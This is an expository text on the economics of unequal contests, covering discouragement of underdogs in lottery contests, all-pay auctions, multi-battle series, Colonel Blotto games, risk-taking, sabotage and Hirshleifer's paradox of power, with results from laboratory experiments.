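In a two-person lottery contest, the underdog stays in because the favourite would make little effort if she dropped out. With two strong contestants, she loses this reason to stay, because they compete with each other whether or not she takes part.

In the raffle for a £100 prize, two people who pay £1 per ticket each buy 25. A third person who has to pay £2 per ticket would buy none, because her first ticket would give her a one in 51 chance of winning, worth only £1.96, and each further ticket would be worth less. If she faced only one of these rivals, she would spend about £22.20 and win a third of the time.

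The limit gets stricter as more strong contestants join. If $m$ equally strong contestants each pay one pound per ticket, an extra person stays out when her tickets cost at least $m/(m-1)$ pounds each. That threshold is 2 pounds with two strong contestants, 1.50 with three, and 1.10 with eleven, so a 10% higher price is enough to keep her out of a field of eleven.

A crowd of weak contestants doesn't have this effect. Suppose one favourite faces several equal underdogs, each trying to win the whole prize for herself. All of them take part, however many there are. At an ability ratio of 10, a single underdog wins 9.1% of the time, and ten underdogs together win 9.9% of the time. Adding more cannot raise their combined chance above 10%, because each newcomer mostly takes chances away from the other underdogs, who spend less as a result.

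An all-pay auction discourages weaker contestants more. If three contestants differ in ability, only the strongest two compete, and the third spends nothing. The second-strongest just breaks even, and the third would have to beat both at a higher cost. This fits the pattern Hillman and Riley described among lobbyists.

The stronger side may also stay out. The economist Rasmusen studied challenges to a political leader and found equilibria in which nobody enters the contest. In some cases the leader survives even though he is weaker than his rivals.

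### The cost of taking part

So far we have assumed that an underdog can compete on as small a scale as she likes. But a lawsuit needs a lawyer and a rebellion needs an organisation before either can achieve anything. Suppose each side has to spend a fixed amount of money or effort before it can compete, and each can see whether the other has done so.

In the lottery contest, the underdog enters only if the entry fee is less than her expected gain from competing, $V/(1+\tau)^2$, where $V$ is the prize and $\tau$ is the ability ratio. If the prize is £100, a fee of £6.25 keeps her out at a ratio of 3, 83 pence at a ratio of 10, and a penny at a ratio of 100. Her chance of winning is roughly inversely proportional to the ability ratio, but her expected gain is roughly inversely proportional to its square, because she spends nearly everything her chance is worth on competing. So a fee the favourite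 would hardly notice can keep out a much weaker rival who would otherwise have had a small but real chance of winning.

The weaker player is more likely to drop out when the contest is more decisive. Once it is too decisive for both sides to choose a steady level of effort, her expected gain from competing is zero, so any entry fee keeps her out.

The result depends on the favourite seeing that the weaker player hasn't paid the fee. If he couldn't see this, he would have to keep up some effort, since she might otherwise pay the fee and win the prize with little effort. She would go back to competing occasionally, as in the decisive contests above.

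### When the difference in effort decides the odds

Under Hirshleifer's difference rule, a side that spends nothing still has some chance of winning, which makes giving up more attractive. He showed that this can lead to one-sided submission, in which only the stronger side spends. Ewerhart's analysis of the same model explains when submission, insurgency and war occur, and a worked example shows how a change in the ability gap can move a conflict from one to another.

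Let $D$ be the underdog's effort minus the favourite's effective effort, and let her chance of winning be

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-D}}$$

One more unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning by at most about 25 percentage points, and the gain is largest when the two sides are level. Suppose a unit of effective effort costs the underdog 1 and the favourite $1/\tau$. If the underdog's stake is worth less than 4 units of effort, no unit is worth its cost to her, so she makes no effort whatever her rival does. If the stakes are too low to justify the cost for either side, neither makes any effort, which Ewerhart calls peace.

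Now let both sides have a stake of 6, so that the underdog has something worth fighting for:

- At an ability ratio of 2, both sides choose their efforts at random, and Ewerhart calls this war.
- At a ratio of 3, the favourite keeps up a steady effective effort of about 3.2. The underdog spends nothing 87% of the time. The other 13% of the time she attacks with about 4.5, which is more than he has in place, and usually wins. Ewerhart calls this insurgency. Her overall chance of winning is about 14%.
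- At a ratio of about 4.3 or more, she never attacks. The favourite's steady effort is too large for her to overcome at a price she would accept. Her chance of winning is 4% at first, and it drops to 1.7% at a ratio of 10, where the favourite spends about 7% of the stake.

Insurgency resembles the decisive contests under the ratio rule, since the weaker side usually stays out but occasionally commits a great deal of effort. Under the ratio rule, though, there is always some chance that she takes part when the two sides choose at the same time. Here she stays out for certain once the gap is wide enough, because the favourite has a reason to make an effort even when he expects no opposition. If neither side made any effort, she would still win half the time. He therefore makes an effort to lower that chance, which also deters her.

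The weaker side can move back up this scale. In Ewerhart's model, submission can turn into insurgency and then into war if the weaker side's costs fall. He suggests the North American fur trade as a possible example, because it made firearms affordable to Native Americans from the early seventeenth century, but he doesn't test this against the history. The stronger side can also bring about war if its stake falls, because holding a steady position every day stops being worthwhile and it begins to withdraw from time to time.

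The distribution of luck matters here as much as it did for total effort. An earlier version of the model, by Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale, assumed uniform luck, as in Drugov and Ryvkin's counterexample. Ewerhart shows that under this assumption the weaker side is certain to submit only if its stake is too low to justify fighting anyone. With a stake of 6 and the same threshold of 4, the underdog would still attack some of the time, however able the favourite became. If luck follows a bell curve, a strong enough favourite can always make the underdog submit. The two versions converge as luck disappears from the contest. With bell-curve luck, expected gains approach those of the all-pay auction, where the underdog gains nothing on average and the favourite gains $V(1-1/\tau)$.

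Several of these results require the weaker side to act at random in the right proportions, which few real combatants would try to calculate. Ewerhart proved that both sides' behaviour still settles into the equilibrium proportions if, in each round, each side simply chooses its best reply to what the other has done so far. This makes the insurgency result more believable for a long guerrilla campaign with many small encounters. In a conflict that happens only once, neither side has a record to learn from, so the weaker side has to decide whether to fight based on what it believes about its opponent.

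## How falling behind changes effort over several rounds

Most wars, lawsuits and election campaigns involve a series of battles, and a gap can open between sides that started out equal. The side that loses the first battle is as able as it was before, but it now needs to win more of the remaining battles than its rival does. Winning the next one is worth less to it, so it spends less. Economists call this the discouragement effect too, and Konrad surveys it in *Dynamic contests and the discouragement effect*.

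### A best-of-three series between equals

Suppose two equally able contestants fight a best-of-three series of lottery battles for a stake of 1, and both see each result before the next battle starts. Klumpp and Polborn (2005) use this case in *Primaries and the New Hampshire Effect* to introduce their model of American presidential primaries. The case has to be solved backwards, from the third battle to the first.

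If each side has won once, the third battle is an ordinary lottery contest for the whole stake. Each side spends 0.25 and wins half the time, so reaching the third battle is worth 0.25 to each.

In the second battle, the leader gets 1 if he wins and drops to a position worth 0.25 if he loses, so he is playing for 0.75. The trailing side gets a position worth 0.25 if she wins and nothing if she loses, so she is playing for 0.25. Between equally able contestants in a lottery, each side's chance is its share of the two stakes added together, which gives him 75% and her 25%. Working back once more gives the first battle:

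| Battle | What winning it is worth | Spending | Chance of winning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, each side | 0.656 | 0.164 | 50% |
| Second, leader | 0.75 | 0.141 | 75% |
| Second, trailing side | 0.25 | 0.047 | 25% |
| Third (if needed), each side | 1 | 0.25 | 50% |

After one loss, the trailing side has to win both remaining battles to take the series. It does so one time in eight, half as often as it would if both sides kept spending equally. In the single lottery contest, an ability gap made both sides cut back by the same amount, so cutting back didn't change the odds. Here the trailing side has less to gain from winning the next battle than the leader does, so it cuts back much more and its odds fall.

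The two sides together also spend less when they fight the battles one after another. They spend 0.64 on average, compared with 0.75 if all three battles took place at once and nobody could fall behind. Klumpp and Polborn found that spending is also lower in longer series, and they attribute this mostly to the unequal incentives after the first result rather than to later battles that become unnecessary.

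An existing ability gap makes this worse. If the favourite is three times as able, the same steps give the underdog a 25% chance of winning a single lottery battle. If both sides always spent equally, she would win a best-of-three 15.6% of the time, because luck matters less in a longer series. In equilibrium she wins only 5.0% of the time. She spends 1.3% of the stake on the first battle, compared with 18.8% in a single battle, because even if she wins it, the rest of the series will be hard. Klumpp and Polborn proved that the stronger campaigner's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of successive battles grows, whereas the weaker side often wins when all the battles happen at once.

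### Primaries, patent races and tugs-of-war

Much of the early formal work on the problem concerned research. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) modelled firms racing through a series of stages towards a patent. They found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that both try harder as the gap narrows. *Racing Under Uncertainty*, a continuous-time version that allows the racers to be unequal from the start, has solutions with a similar discouragement effect.

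Klumpp and Polborn's evidence comes from campaign spending. In the 1980 Republican primaries, George Bush and Ronald Reagan spent about three-quarters of their budgets in states that voted before the end of March, though those states had less than a fifth of the delegates. The model predicts this because early battles matter more when the loser of one eases off in the next. But other theories predict it too. Voters may like backing winners, or may treat early results as information about the candidates, and either would make early spending worthwhile even if no rival ever became discouraged.

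How much a loss discourages a contestant depends on how reliably greater effort wins each battle. *Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock 2006) models every battle as an all-pay auction, in which the side that exerts more effort always wins. When equals compete for the whole stake in one such auction, they exert so much effort that neither gains anything on average. In a best-of-three series between equals, the side that loses the first battle therefore has nothing to gain from drawing level, so it gives up and the leader wins the second battle without effort. Total effort does not fall, because the two sides put as much into the first battle as they would have put into a single contest for the stake.

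A side that values the prize more than its rival can keep the advantage after losing a battle. By Konrad and Kovenock's formula, a side that values the prize three times as much keeps the advantage as long as it needs fewer than three times as many further wins as its rival does. If it loses the first battle of a best-of-three series, it still wins the series 62.5% of the time.

In a tug-of-war, the first contestant to get a set number of wins ahead is the winner, and each loss cancels a win. The contest could go on forever, but Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) showed in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* that this doesn't give the trailing side more hope. As a lead grows, the leader's chance of final victory approaches certainty, even when the finish is a long way off.

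They also put limits on total spending. If a contest between equals could end after $L$ battles, and every battle follows the lottery rule, the two sides together spend less than

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{4^{L}}\right)V$$

This limit is loose. It allows 75% of the stake for a single battle, where the two sides spend 50%, and about 94% for a best-of-three, where they spend 64%. Deng and colleagues proved a stronger result for a tug-of-war, where total spending stays below some fixed share of the stake however large the required lead is. Solving the first few cases shows that spending levels off early. The two sides spend 50% of the stake when one win is enough, 62.8% when a contestant must lead by two, and 63.2% when he must lead by three. In the last case, a contestant who is one win ahead wins the next battle 81% of the time, and one who is two ahead wins it 98% of the time.

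### Leads that don't last

Deng and colleagues attribute the discouragement to rules under which only the number of wins matters. An early win then counts as much as a late one, so a lead can build up without limit.

A trailing contestant tries harder when winning requires consecutive victories rather than a lead. In a tug-of-war that needs a lead of two, a contestant who is one behind only draws level by winning the next battle, and she wins it 19% of the time. If the rule is two wins in a row, the same win puts her in the lead, so she fights harder and wins it a third of the time. Total spending is then 68.4% of the stake, compared with 62.8% in the tug-of-war. As the required run gets longer, spending approaches the whole stake, and a short winning streak barely changes the odds of winning the contest.

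Random shocks work in a similar way. If the score in a tug-of-war has some chance of resetting to zero after each battle, and the lead required to win is large enough, spending again approaches the whole stake. Deng and colleagues proved that this happens exactly when each side can expect to be in a weak position at some point before the end, so that almost any lead will be reversed. They suggest technological change as an example, citing Nokia and Kodak, which lost their leads when smartphones and digital cameras replaced their products. However, their model assumes equally able contestants. A reset returns the trailing side to its starting position, which is already poor for an underdog.

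Konrad and Kovenock studied another way to keep the trailing side in the contest, which is to attach a prize to each battle as well as to the series. In war this could be a captured city, and in research a discovery that is useful in itself. In a best-of-five series of all-pay auctions between equals, each battle might be worth a tenth of the main stake. At two wins to nil, both sides then fight only for the battle prize, because neither expects the result to change who wins the series, and the trailing side wins that battle half the time. But at two wins to one, the leader has its whole advantage to defend, and the trailing side wins the next battle less than 5% of the time. A side that is two down wins the series about once in 90 attempts, so the battle prize keeps it fighting but gives it little chance of the main stake.

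These prizes can also lead a contestant to spend several times what the overall prize is worth. Whenever the score is level, each side plays for the whole stake again, whatever it has already spent, and the score may return to level many times. Konrad and Kovenock offer this as one reason why wars may last so long and destroy so much.

### Last stands

In all of these models, losing only means going without the prize. *From Custer to Thermopylae* (Gelder, 2014) adds a penalty for losing the whole contest and assumes that contestants care less about later outcomes. The trailing side then makes a last stand to avoid the penalty instead of giving up, and the leader defends its lead if it is threatened. Close races are common when the penalty is large compared with the prize.

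A penalty for losing the series doesn't by itself improve the trailing side's odds. In the best-of-three lottery series, a penalty equal to the prize doubles the stakes for both sides. After the first round, the trailing side and the leader both spend twice as much as they would without the penalty, so the trailing side still wins the series one time in eight.

A trailing contestant who wins a battle postpones the penalty even if she loses in the end, so she has more reason to fight if contestants discount the future. Suppose the prize is 1 and the penalty is 3. Without discounting, winning the second battle is worth 3 to the leader and 1 to her. If contestants discount the outcome by 10% for each further battle, it is worth 2.8 to him and 1.2 to her, and her chance of winning it rises from 25% to 30%. If they discount by half, it is worth 2 to each and their chances are even. At that discount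 rate, she outspends him if the penalty is larger than 3.

So a last stand is most likely when defeat would be terrible and surviving another round is valuable in itself. Mild impatience has little effect in a short series like this one.

### What people do when they fall behind

Laboratory contestants don't give up as readily as the models predict. In *New Hampshire Effect*, Mago and Sheremeta (2017) compared battles fought one after another with battles fought all at once. In the sequential contests, the winner of the first battle won the series much more often than the loser. But losers of the first battle did not cut their spending in the second, and winners raised theirs when theory predicted a decrease. Early winners in this experiment therefore kept their advantage by spending more, rather than because their rivals were discouraged. Total spending was higher in the sequential contests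 than in the simultaneous ones, the reverse of the prediction.

Gelder and Kovenock (2015), in *Dynamic behavior and player types in majoritarian multi-battle contests*, tested last stands by running contests with and without a penalty for losing. Escalation was the most common pattern, which the theory did not predict. Last stands and surrender also occurred, at rates that varied with the size of the penalty. The evidence was clearer in individual players' behaviour than in the averages, because people tended to stick to one type of behaviour.

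*Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Goel, Yan and Zeidel, 2025) reports an experiment on how the size of a lead affects effort. At NYU Abu Dhabi, 180 students bid against each other in pairs for a prize of 20 dirhams. Each student made two bids. The higher total won, and both students paid everything they had bid. Between bids, each student learned either the exact amount of the other's first bid, whether it was higher or lower than their own, whether it reached 5 dirhams, or whether it reached 10, depending on the round. Every student played 20 paid-format rounds against changing opponents, five under each kind of feedback.

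In theory, each student should then bid nothing more with a probability equal to the lead as a share of the prize, so a 10-dirham lead should make both sides stop half the time. In the regressions for rounds with exact feedback, a trailing student who had first bid nothing has an estimated 18% chance of stopping with no gap and 48% with a 10-dirham gap. For the leader, the chances are 17% and 15%. At a 10-dirham gap, the average second bid should be 2.5 dirhams for the leader and 7.5 for the trailing student, but the estimates are about 8 and 7.8. The trailing students were therefore somewhat discouraged, while the leaders hardly relaxed.

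These estimates are rough, since the regressions explain at most 7% of the variation in any of these choices. Goel and colleagues also added their two hypotheses about discouragement after registering the study's plan. The students' own bids created the gaps, so those who bid little at first may already have been less competitive. Goel and colleagues suggest repeating the test with leads that the experimenter sets.

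In the experiment, money already spent also kept trailing students in the contest. Among students trailing by the same amount, each extra dirham in the first bid was associated with about half a dirham more in the second. The first bid could not be recovered, so it should not have affected the second. Leaders showed no clear effect of this kind. About one in ten total bids exceeded the value of the prize. The type of feedback had no detectable effect on total spending.

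In a knockout tournament, a contestant can be discouraged by a rival she hasn't met yet. *Heterogeneity in rent-seeking contests with multiple stages* (Hörtnagl-Pozzo, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 400 participants played two-round lottery tournaments, with four players competing for a prize of 240 points in each. Strong players paid 1 point per lottery ball, and weak players paid 2.5. If two weak players meet in the first round and the winner will face a strong player in the final, each should spend only 4.9 points, because a place in that final is worth so little. If all four players were weak, each should spend 15.

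The weak players did not cut back in the first round or in finals against strong opponents, and in those finals they sometimes spent more than they did against equals. Strong players did spend less against weak ones, as predicted. Total spending in the unequal tournaments was therefore not reliably lower. Hörtnagl-Pozzo and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy winning for its own sake, especially against someone with an advantage, but acknowledge that this doesn't explain everything they observed.

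*Leading-effect, risk-taking, and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* tested the theory where rewards are larger, in two-stage ties between professional sports teams. The theory predicts that the team ahead after the first stage gains an advantage in the second because it has more to play for. The data did not support this, or the related predictions that leaders sabotage their rivals and that trailing teams take more risks.

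## What keeps a weaker side fighting

Discouragement in these models depends partly on assuming that the underdog values winning no more than the favourite does, that she can spend as much as she likes, that anything she doesn't spend keeps its value, and that she can improve her chances only by trying harder. At least one of these assumptions is often false for real underdogs. Some also enjoy winning for its own sake or make a last stand, but even an underdog who cares only about her expected gain may have good reason to keep fighting.

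### When the underdog has more to lose

Let the underdog's stake be $V_u$ and the favourite's $V_f$, in a lottery contest with ability ratio $\tau$. The same steps as before give

$$\text{underdog's chance}=\frac{V_u}{V_u+\tau V_f}$$

Each side spends the same fraction of its own stake, equal to the favourite's chance times the underdog's chance. For an ability ratio of 10, and with everything measured as a multiple of the favourite's stake:

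| Underdog's stake | Underdog spends | Favourite spends | Underdog's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 23% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 100 | 8.3 | 0.08 | 91% |

If the weaker side has a tenth of the favourite's ability but values the prize ten times as much, the contest is exactly even. The weaker side then puts in effort equal to two and a half times what the prize is worth to the favourite. If the weaker side values the prize a hundred times as much, the favourite becomes the discouraged one. He cuts his effort by two-thirds compared with the even match, because the prize doesn't justify more effort against such a determined opponent.

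The stakes affect the odds only through their ratio. If the underdog and the favourite are both fighting for survival, her odds go back to 9%.

Someone who would give any amount of effort to win has an infinite stake, and under the formula she is certain to win. But the effort she can make is limited.

### When the underdog runs out of resources

Suppose the underdog can spend at most half of what the prize is worth to the favourite. At an ability ratio of 10 this limit starts to matter once her stake is about 2.9 times his. Beyond that she would like to spend more and can't. The favourite's best response to her maximum is to spend 17% of his stake, and her odds stop at

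$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{10}}\approx 22\%$$

however much she wants to win. At a ratio of 100 they stop at 7%. The square root also means that quadrupling her resources only doubles her odds. To reach even odds she has to be able to spend $\tau/4$ times the favourite's stake, or 25 times at a ratio of 100.

A spending limit hurts the underdog much more in an all-pay auction. If the favourite knows that she can't spend more than 5% of his stake, he can guarantee victory by spending just over that. In equilibrium he sometimes spends that much and sometimes less, and she competes one time in 20. If their stakes are equal, she wins about one time in 800.

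If her stake then rises to ten times his, she wins only one time in 800. Without the limit, the higher stake would have given her even odds, but now she can't respond by spending more. The favourite also knows that she will take any opening, so he spends the full 5% on 95% of occasions instead of half. A higher stake can therefore hurt an underdog who has no reserves and no chance of a lucky win, though it helps one who has either.

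### When unspent resources are worthless

If an army exists only to defend a country, the soldiers it held back are of little use once the country falls. When resources have no other use, a side gives up nothing by committing them, so it has no reason to hold back. Both sides then use everything they have and decide only where to use it.

The *Colonel Blotto game*, which the mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921, deals with this situation. Two commanders divide fixed forces among several fronts without knowing how the other has divided his. The larger force wins each front, and each side's payoff is the share of fronts it wins. Roberson's 2006 article *The Colonel Blotto Game* solved it for forces of any two sizes and three or more fronts. Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, a correction to that article, gives formulas for an underdog with somewhere between $1/(n-1)$ and $2/n$ of the favourite's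 force, where $n$ is the number of fronts. She leaves each front empty with probability $1-2/n$, and her expected share of the fronts is

$$\frac{2}{n}-\frac{2}{n^2}\cdot\frac{\text{favourite's force}}{\text{underdog's force}}$$

In a contest over 20 fronts, the underdog has one unit of force and the favourite has ten. On average, she contests two fronts with half a unit each and abandons the rest. He covers all 20, also with an average of half a unit each. Because their forces are equal on average where she competes, she wins half of those fronts, or 5% of the total.

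If she spread her force evenly, with a twentieth of a unit on each front, he could beat her everywhere with little more than one of his ten units. Concentrating on a few fronts protects her because he can't tell which ones she has chosen. Her odds are the same as in the all-pay auction at an ability ratio of 10, but instead of usually giving up, she always fights and abandons most of the fronts.

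Her share depends on the number of fronts:

- With ten or fewer she wins nothing, because he can send as much to every front as she has in total.
- With 11 she wins 1.7% of them, and with 15 she wins 4.4%.
- From 20 upwards she wins 5%, and extra fronts no longer help.

A weaker side may want to open new fronts if it can. *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010) models a contest in which both sides can add battlefields before the fighting starts. In the model, the weaker side adds some once the gap in resources is wide enough, and the stronger side never does.

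People play this game roughly as the theory predicts. *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009) reports that laboratory players with fewer resources left some battlefields empty at random, while those with more covered every battlefield with varying amounts. In another version of the game, a lottery decided each battlefield. In theory, the weaker side should then spread its force evenly, because the first few units on any battlefield raise the odds most. With a tenth of its opponent's force, it would win 9.1% of the battlefields on average. The results supported the main predictions for both versions.

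Winning 5% of the fronts is worth something if each front has its own value, such as a town or a seat in a legislature, but an underdog who needs a majority of the fronts to survive gains very little by contesting only two of the 20.

The assumption that unspent resources are worthless also applies to the favourite, and it hurts the weaker side because it gives him no reason to hold anything back. *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2010) drops the assumption for both sides. With ten fronts and the same forces, one unit against ten, the favourite wins everything in the classic game. If unspent units keep their value and each front is worth one unit, he sends only about 2.2 of his ten units and keeps the rest for other purposes. The weaker side still sends everything she has, and she wins 22% of the fronts.

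But if each front is worth ten units, he sends 9.5. She now sends half a unit on average and wins 0.5%. So she does best when her own resources have no other use and the favourite's have many. *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* (Kaźmierowski, 2024) showed that any such game with costly resources is equivalent to a classic Blotto game with one more battlefield. This makes it practical to compute the solution for cases too complicated for a formula.

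### Riskier methods

An underdog may not be able to match the favourite's average performance, but she can sometimes choose how much her own performance varies. A football team that is losing late in a match can send its goalkeeper forward for a corner. This makes the team more likely both to score and to concede, but conceding another goal matters little when it is already losing.

Kräkel and Sliwka (2001), in *Risk Taking in Asymmetric Tournaments*, added this choice to the rank-order tournament. Each contestant first picks a safe or a risky method, then both see the choices and decide how hard to work. Luck and the cost of effort work as in the earlier tournament example. If $d$ is the favourite's lead and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference in luck, both sides choose the effort

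$$\frac{V}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $c$ sets how costly effort is and $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve.

An underdog who is two standard deviations behind wins 2.3% of the time. If she adopts a method that doubles the standard deviation, she wins 16% of the time. She can do this alone, because the favourite's caution doesn't remove the added luck. The method can even be worse on average, since it lowers her odds only if it more than doubles her deficit.

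Risk also makes both sides try harder. In this example, each makes about 2.2 times as much effort as before, because a near-tie is more likely and effort is therefore more likely to decide the result. By the formula, effort is highest when $\sigma$ equals the lead. If $\sigma$ is smaller, the result is too predictable to be worth much effort, and if it is larger, luck matters so much that effort achieves too little.

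This gives the underdog a reason to hesitate over the risky method, since she would have to work harder in the livelier contest. Kräkel and Sliwka conclude that if the prize is large enough compared with the cost of effort, she will choose the safe method to limit her effort. That condition seems hard to meet in practice. In the example, she would prefer the safe method only if the prize were so large that her effort under it cost at least 3.4% of the prize, for a 2.3% chance of winning. She would then do better to make no effort, which the solution doesn't allow for.

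When the gap is large, the favourite always picks the safe method, which keeps his chance of winning high and his effort low.

Equally matched contestants also gamble, but for a different reason. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, found that tournaments lead to excessive risk and little effort. When two equals both take more risk, their odds stay the same but effort becomes less useful, so both can work less hard. He proposes giving the top prize for the most moderate output instead of the highest.

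Contestants can also differ only in how much they value winning. Kräkel (2007), in *Optimal Risk Taking in an Uneven Tournament Game with Risk Averse Players*, found that the one with the smaller stake wants as much risk as possible, because with unlimited luck both sides stop working and each wins half the time. In one version of the model, the contestant who dislikes risk more has the smaller stake, so he chooses more risk to avoid working hard for a prize he values less. Kräkel also found that, under other assumptions about preferences and the burden of effort, an underdog can have better odds with less risk.

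How much can risk do for an underdog if she can design any gamble she likes? Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, studied contestants who choose their effort and then add any random element that leaves their average output unchanged, provided output can't fall below zero. Their example is the Rainhill Trials of 1829, which a railway company held to find the best locomotive. One entrant, *Cycloped*, was powered by a horse and fairly predictable, while *Novelty* was an untried design that might have been extremely powerful or failed spectacularly. (*Rocket*, a steam engine that combined several recent innovations, won.)

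Their contestants are equals and use luck much as Hvide's do. By a formula in their 2023 draft, if the cost of effort is its square and the prize is 1, two contestants each choose an effort of 0.5 and gamble with it, at a cost of 0.25. If they couldn't gamble, they would vary their effort instead, and it would average 0.67. Their average cost would be 0.5, which is twice as much and equals the full value of an even chance at the prize.

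The same kind of gamble works for unequal contestants. Suppose the underdog's average output is a tenth of the favourite's, the higher output always wins, and neither can change their average. Without risk, she always loses. If both can take any fair gamble, her best strategy is to produce nothing nine times out of ten and match the favourite's distribution of outputs the rest of the time. She then wins half of the contests in which she competes, or 5% overall, the same as the Blotto commander who abandons nine fronts in ten.

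The evidence that trailing contestants gamble is mixed. Kräkel cites two studies in which mutual fund managers who were likely to lose the year's rankings took more risk, and one in which professional football teams took more risk when they were behind. None of these studies measured effort. The two-stage sports ties described above did not show trailing teams taking more risks.

### Sabotage

An underdog can also try to weaken the favourite. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) defines sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that reduces a rival's chance of winning, and finds it in sport, war, promotion tournaments and political campaigns.

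Sabotage suits the underdog because she may be as good at it as the favourite. A mediocre engineer can't design a better engine than a brilliant one, but she may be just as able to loosen a bolt. The favourite is also the better target. If an hour of sabotage ruins a tenth of a rival's work, it destroys ten times as much when the rival is ten times as productive. *Sabotage in Contests* notes that contestants aim most sabotage at the most able among them. It adds that the possibility of sabotage makes everyone put less effort into productive work and may weaken policies such as affirmative action.

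In the lottery contest, if the underdog can sabotage the favourite before they compete and cut the favourite's ability advantage from 10:1 to 5:1, her chance of winning rises from 9% to 17%. Each side then spends 14% of the stake, up from 8%, because the match is closer. After subtracting her own spending, her expected gain rises by about 2% of the stake, so that is the most she would pay for the sabotage.

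Sabotage lowers the favourite's expected gain by 13% of the stake, and preventing it is worth nearly seven times as much to him as carrying it out is to the underdog. Sabotage is therefore a good option for an underdog when it takes few resources or when the favourite doesn't expect it. If the favourite can protect himself with similar resources, he usually will.

### The paradox of power

These mechanisms all concern a prize of fixed size. In many conflicts, the two sides also produce the wealth they fight over, so fighting more means producing less. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that poorer combatants in such conflicts often improve their position relative to richer ones, because it is rational for them to invest relatively more in fighting.

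In the simplest version, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, which they split by applying the ratio rule to what each put into fighting. Moving a unit of resources from production to fighting shrinks the pool by one unit, and a side bears only its own share of that loss. A side with a small share therefore gives up less by fighting more.

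Suppose decisiveness is 1, and one side starts with 75 units and the other with 25. Each puts 25 into fighting, which is a third of the richer side's resources and all of the poorer side's. The remaining 50 units form the pool, which they split equally, so the poorer side still has 25 and the richer side drops from 75 to 25. Both sides put the same amount into fighting and share the pool equally, however unequal their starting resources, as long as the poorer side has enough to do so.

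When the gap is wider the poorer side runs out of resources. With 100 units against 10 it spends all ten on fighting, but the richer side now outspends it. These are the results as conflict becomes more decisive:

| Decisiveness | Richer side spends on fighting | Poorer side's share of the pool | Poorer side's final income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2 | 30% | 23.2 |
| 2 | 23.5 | 15% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 9.1% | 7.2 |

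The poorer side starts with 9.1% of all resources. When decisiveness is 1, it more than doubles its income, and at 2 it still ends up with more than its starting share. The advantage disappears at around 3, and above that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one, as Hirshleifer found for sufficiently decisive conflicts.

The paradox also depends on the type of conflict. Cruz and Torrens (2019), in *The paradox of power revisited*, modelled groups that fight each other while their own members fight over how to divide what the group has. The poorer side did relatively well in conflict within a group, but not between groups.

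In Hirshleifer's model, the poorer side has fewer resources, but each unit it spends on fighting is as effective as its rival's. With 100 units against 10 and a decisiveness of 1, the richer side spends 23 units on fighting. If its fighting is also ten times as effective, it needs to spend only 9. The poorer side still spends all its resources on fighting. It gets 10% of the pool, an income of 9 units, slightly less than the 10 it would have had if neither side had fought.

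## Experiments and tournaments between people of unequal ability

The models make conflicting predictions about unequal contests, and only some of those predictions match how people behave. Laboratory experiments are well suited to testing them because the experimenter can set the ability gap and see exactly how much each person spends. Sports tournaments involve professionals and large prizes, but researchers usually see only performance, which depends on skill, nerves and luck as well as effort.

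### A raffle with a twofold gap

For *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, March and Sahm (2016) ran the lottery contest with 192 participants at the Technical University of Munich. Each played 30 rounds against changing opponents and had 600 points to spend in every round. The prize was 200 points in each of the first 20 rounds and 1,000 in each of the last ten, and a point was worth one cent. Everyone got one ticket per point spent in half the sessions, while in the other half one person in each pair got two.

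The table compares their average spending in the later rounds, after some practice, with the lottery formula:

| | Prize of 200 points | Prize of 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| Equal match, predicted | 50 | 250 |
| Equal match, actual | 60.3 | 260.3 |
| Unequal match, predicted for each side | 44.4 | 222.2 |
| Underdog, actual | 54.0 | 191.2 |
| Favourite, actual | 58.7 | 259.0 |

This tests all four claims except the one about quitting. With the large prize, underdogs spent 27% less than people in equal matches, more than twice the 11% cut the model predicts. Favourites barely changed their spending. Total spending fell by 14%, which is close to the prediction, but almost all of the fall came from underdogs. At these average spending levels, the underdog wins 27% of the time, compared with 33% if both sides spend equally.

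With the small prize, underdogs cut their effort by 10%, about as much as the model predicts. The reduction is statistically significant only when March and Sahm adjust for participants' personal characteristics.

The evidence about favourites is weaker than it looks. With the large prize, their estimated change is a fall of 1.4 points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 44 to a rise of about 41, and the 28-point fall predicted by the standard model is well inside that range. So the experiment shows that underdogs cut back more than they should, but it can't show that favourites don't cut back.

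Underdogs' spending on the large prize also rose from 155 points in the first three rounds to 230 in the last three. By then they were spending only 10% less than evenly matched players, almost exactly as predicted. But different people were playing the weaker role in the later rounds, so the rise doesn't show that discouragement fades with practice. March and Sahm gave that role first to the more cautious half of each session and then to the less cautious half, and cautious people spent less when the prize was large.

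### Disappointment and loss aversion

March and Sahm explain their result by *disappointment aversion*, an idea that Gill and Prowse applied to a real-effort competition in 2012. People dislike doing worse than they expected. A favourite expects to win, so losing would hurt him more than it would hurt an underdog, who expects little. Winning is therefore worth more to the favourite.

In the simplest version of their model, someone who expects to win with probability $q$ competes as if the prize were worth

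$$(1+\beta q)\times\text{prize}$$

where $\beta$ measures how much disappointment hurts. If $\beta$ is 1, a favourite who expects an 80% chance competes as if a 1,000-point prize were worth 1,800. An underdog who expects a 20% chance competes as if it were worth 1,200. Disappointment therefore works like an unequal stake, and it gives more motivation to the side that already has the advantage.

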